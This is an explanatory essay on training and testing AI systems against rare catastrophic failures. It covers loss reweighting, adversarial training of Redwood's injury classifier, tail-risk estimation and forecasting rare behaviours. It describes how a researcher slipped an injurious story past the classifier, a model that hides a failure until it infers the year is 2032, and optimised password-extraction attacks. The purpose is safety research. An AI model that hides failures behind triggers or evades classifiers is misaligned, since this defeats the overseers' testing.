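Large language models don't fit all their pretraining text, so the effect of loss weights shouldn't fade during pretraining as it did in the image classifiers. Fading is more likely when a developer fine-tunes a model on a few thousand examples for many passes. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls reweighting one of the most prominent tools for improving training data. Some methods weight individual examples, and others weight whole domains, often after trials with small models.

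*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports on 6.9-billion-parameter language models trained from scratch on data that differed only in its text about AI systems. Adding more synthetic examples of AI systems handling high-stakes situations well made the models notably better aligned. This supports oversampling, but the models were all the same size, so the result doesn't show whether the examples helped by changing how the models used scarce capacity.

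Weighting by word frequency would be a poor substitute. Shao (2025), in *Power-Law Decay Loss for Text Generation Finetuning*, proposes giving each token a weight of

w = 1/(frequency + ε)^α,

where ε is a small constant and α sets how strongly the method favours rare tokens. Shao reports no experiments. With α at 0.5, a token that appears once in 10 million would count 100 times as much as one that appears once in 1,000. That could help with rare surnames, but it would give less weight to the common words that make up a refusal, however dangerous the request.

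Distillation experiments that vary both the loss weight and the student's size seem to be lacking. Researchers could train a teacher to refuse prompts that contain a trigger, then distill it into students of several sizes, with weights of 1, 25 and 1,000 on the examples with the trigger. The number of examples should stay the same across runs. If higher weights then helped small students much more than large ones, limited capacity would be a likely explanation.

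### What the extra weight costs

Capacity that a model uses for rare inputs is unavailable for common ones. In their worst-group study, Sagawa and colleagues also compared training on average loss with training that weights each example in inverse proportion to its group's frequency, choosing the best settings for each method. In the third dataset, MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

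| Dataset | Measure | Average loss | Weighted groups | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Average accuracy | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| Birds | Worst-group accuracy | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | Average accuracy | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Hair colour | Worst-group accuracy | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | Average accuracy | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| MultiNLI | Worst-group accuracy | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

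Worst-group training lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. Weighting did nearly as well on the photographs but lowered both scores on MultiNLI, apparently because it emphasised the rarest group too much and the others too little. The rarest group in each dataset made up about 1 per cent of the training examples, so these figures may not apply to one-in-a-million requests.

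Giving dangerous inputs more weight can also cause false alarms. Suppose that one in 10,000 questions of a certain kind is dangerous, and the student can't tell it from the harmless ones. If the dangerous question has a weight of 10,000, the student minimises its loss by refusing about half of all questions of that kind.

This happens because the weight depends on the right answer. If the developer gives the same weight to every question of that kind, including the harmless ones, the refusal rate that minimises the loss stays at one in 10,000. The extra weight then only increases how much the student can reduce its loss by learning how the dangerous question differs. A developer who oversamples dangerous requests should therefore also oversample harmless requests that resemble them. If some over-refusal is acceptable, the developer can set the refusal threshold to allow it.

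### Learning with catastrophes

A developer can't weight an input that nobody has thought of. Christiano's framework for learning with catastrophes starts from this problem. A catastrophe is an event so bad that it must not happen even once. During training, an overseer can judge whether any course of events, real or hypothetical, is catastrophic, but there is no time to ask the overseer once the system is in use.

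In principle, the developer could repeat the following steps before using the system.

1. Run the system in every possible situation.
2. If it does something catastrophic, add that case to the training data with a penalty.
3. Train the system again, and stop when the search finds no more catastrophes.

A competent learner needs only a limited number of rounds. How often a situation occurs makes no difference, because the search covers every situation. But the number of possible situations grows exponentially, so nobody could run the full search. The framework also assumes that at least one way of behaving is never catastrophic. This assumption requires the overseer to judge the system's decisions as well as the outcome, since some outcomes could be disastrous whatever the system did.

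Adversarial training replaces the full search with an adversary, a person or model that looks for situations in which the system fails. The developer hopes that if a good adversary can't find a failure, everyday use won't produce one either. Christiano thinks this method has serious problems and can't work on its own. He gives the example of a system whose Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. A year of searching would find about 25 failures. Finding ten more would take a thousand years, but millions of users could easily use the system for that long in total.

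### The injury classifier experiment

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tested adversarial training at Redwood Research on a task where failure did no real harm. A language model continued short stories by one sentence, and a classifier with 304 million parameters had to block every continuation that introduced an injury. The researchers counted a missed injury as a catastrophe.

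The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts, about 10 per cent of them injurious, and sampled the injurious ones up to five times as often. They then collected three sets of adversarial examples, retraining the classifier after each. Contractors wrote 1,492 by hand, a language model produced another 12,514 by paraphrasing, and contractors wrote 4,904 more with a tool that suggested word swaps to lower the classifier's score.

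Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. But it made no detectable difference on ordinary stories. The original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injurious continuations in an ordinary test set, though the true miss rate could be as high as about one in 400.

The low miss rate came mainly from a very cautious threshold. The classifier blocked any continuation with a score above about 0.2 per cent, which included roughly a quarter of the harmless ones. This hardly affected the quality of the stories, because the language model could write another continuation. An assistant that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be much less useful, since the user might have no acceptable alternative.

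The team later decided that its first public account was too positive. One researcher took about 40 minutes to write a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, and the final classifier gave it a 0.10 per cent chance of containing an injury. The classifier had also failed to learn from the adversarial examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50 per cent, it labelled more than 99 per cent of a separate set of tool-assisted examples as safe, although most of them described injuries.

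The team suggested that its small models weren't capable enough to learn much from so few adversarial examples. Another possible explanation is that the tool-assisted examples had too little weight, since they made up only about 3 per cent of the training data. The team also suspected that the classifier had learned telltale signs of the contractors' attacks instead of becoming more reliable in general. It recommended retraining more often and rewarding contractors for finding the most blatant failures instead of borderline ones.

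### Estimating failures too rare to sample

If a failure is too rare to find, a developer might still estimate its probability. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of a model that behaves catastrophically only when 20 internal features are strong at once, each of which is strong on 1 per cent of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody would find such an input by sampling, but someone who understood the network could see that a catastrophe was possible.

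One of the proposed methods builds a simplified statistical model of the network's activations and fits it to be accurate on average, which brings back the original problem. The simplified model could leave out a feature for lethality, because that feature might be informative about catastrophes but almost useless for describing typical inputs. The Center considers finding a better loss for this purpose a major open question.

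*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. A rare output was one particular token being the model's top choice for the next token. The true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion samples, ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

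The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects the estimate for the search. Suppose a triggering input has a probability of 10⁻⁸ in normal use and 10⁻² in the search. Each hit then counts as a millionth of a hit, so about 655 hits in 65,536 runs would give the correct estimate of 10⁻⁸. The method can fail badly if the search finds no triggering input.

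Wu and Hilton also tried splitting each of the model's final activations into two parts and recombining the parts from different inputs. This turns 65,000 real activations into more than 4 billion artificial ones, and doesn't require finding a triggering input. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which isn't generally true. It was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling.

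Importance sampling could miss a model that deliberately hides its failures. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. To trigger the failure, a tester would have to write documents that convincingly seemed to come from 2032. A method that examined the network's internals might reveal that the failure would occur if several date detectors were active together. No such method exists for large language models, and Hilton's group has turned to theoretical work on simpler networks.

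Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, break a rare event into a series of more common ones. Their method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats the process. If a tenth of the activations pass each of nine levels, the estimate is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. This method was often more accurate than Wu and Hilton's recombination method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer trying to rule out a catastrophe would probably prefer an overestimate to an underestimate.

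### Forecasting from the worst test results

A developer can also extrapolate from the worst results in an ordinary test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the ten prompts most likely to produce a bad output. It gives each prompt a score of −ln(−ln p), where p is the probability that the prompt produces that output. It then fits a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score higher, and extends the line to rarer prompts.

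Suppose one prompt in 1,000 scores above −2, and a score of −2 means a 0.06 per cent chance of a bad output. If the score rises by 0.5 each time prompts become ten times rarer, one prompt in a million scores above −0.5. That prompt would produce a bad output at least 19 per cent of the time, even though no prompt in the test came close to that rate.

In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show that such forecasts usually overestimate the risk, which is the safer error. But the forecasts can badly underestimate it if a rare type of failure is missing from the test and appears in use, because the worst test results then come from ordinary failures and contain no information about the missing type.

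To reduce this error, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned models to fail in ways that were easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a pool of tasks into a small test set and a larger deployment set, forecast the worst deployment failures from the test set, and trained the model to reduce the forecast error. At first, models often became more predictable by failing more. The researchers therefore blocked any change that would make the model riskier on a task, so that the direct way to correct an underestimated risk was to make the failure less likely.

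In one experiment, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters had to keep a password secret, and a few rare prompts were optimised attacks. Fine-tuning reduced the squared forecast error for the worst prompt about 60-fold on passwords the model hadn't trained with. Training directly against leaks made the model about equally safe, but it reduced that error less than 20-fold and changed the model's ordinary behaviour over 100 times as much.

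In a second experiment, a program had to cross a grid while avoiding traps. About 0.15 per cent of the grids were full of traps, so most test sets contained no such grids, while a deployment set contained about three. Fine-tuning reduced the squared forecast error 14-fold, about as much as ordinary training against failures did, and cut the worst loss of reward to less than a third of its original size.

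Both experiments used small models and types of failure that the researchers had created. The training pools contained the same types of failure as the tests, so neither experiment tested the models on a danger that nobody had anticipated.
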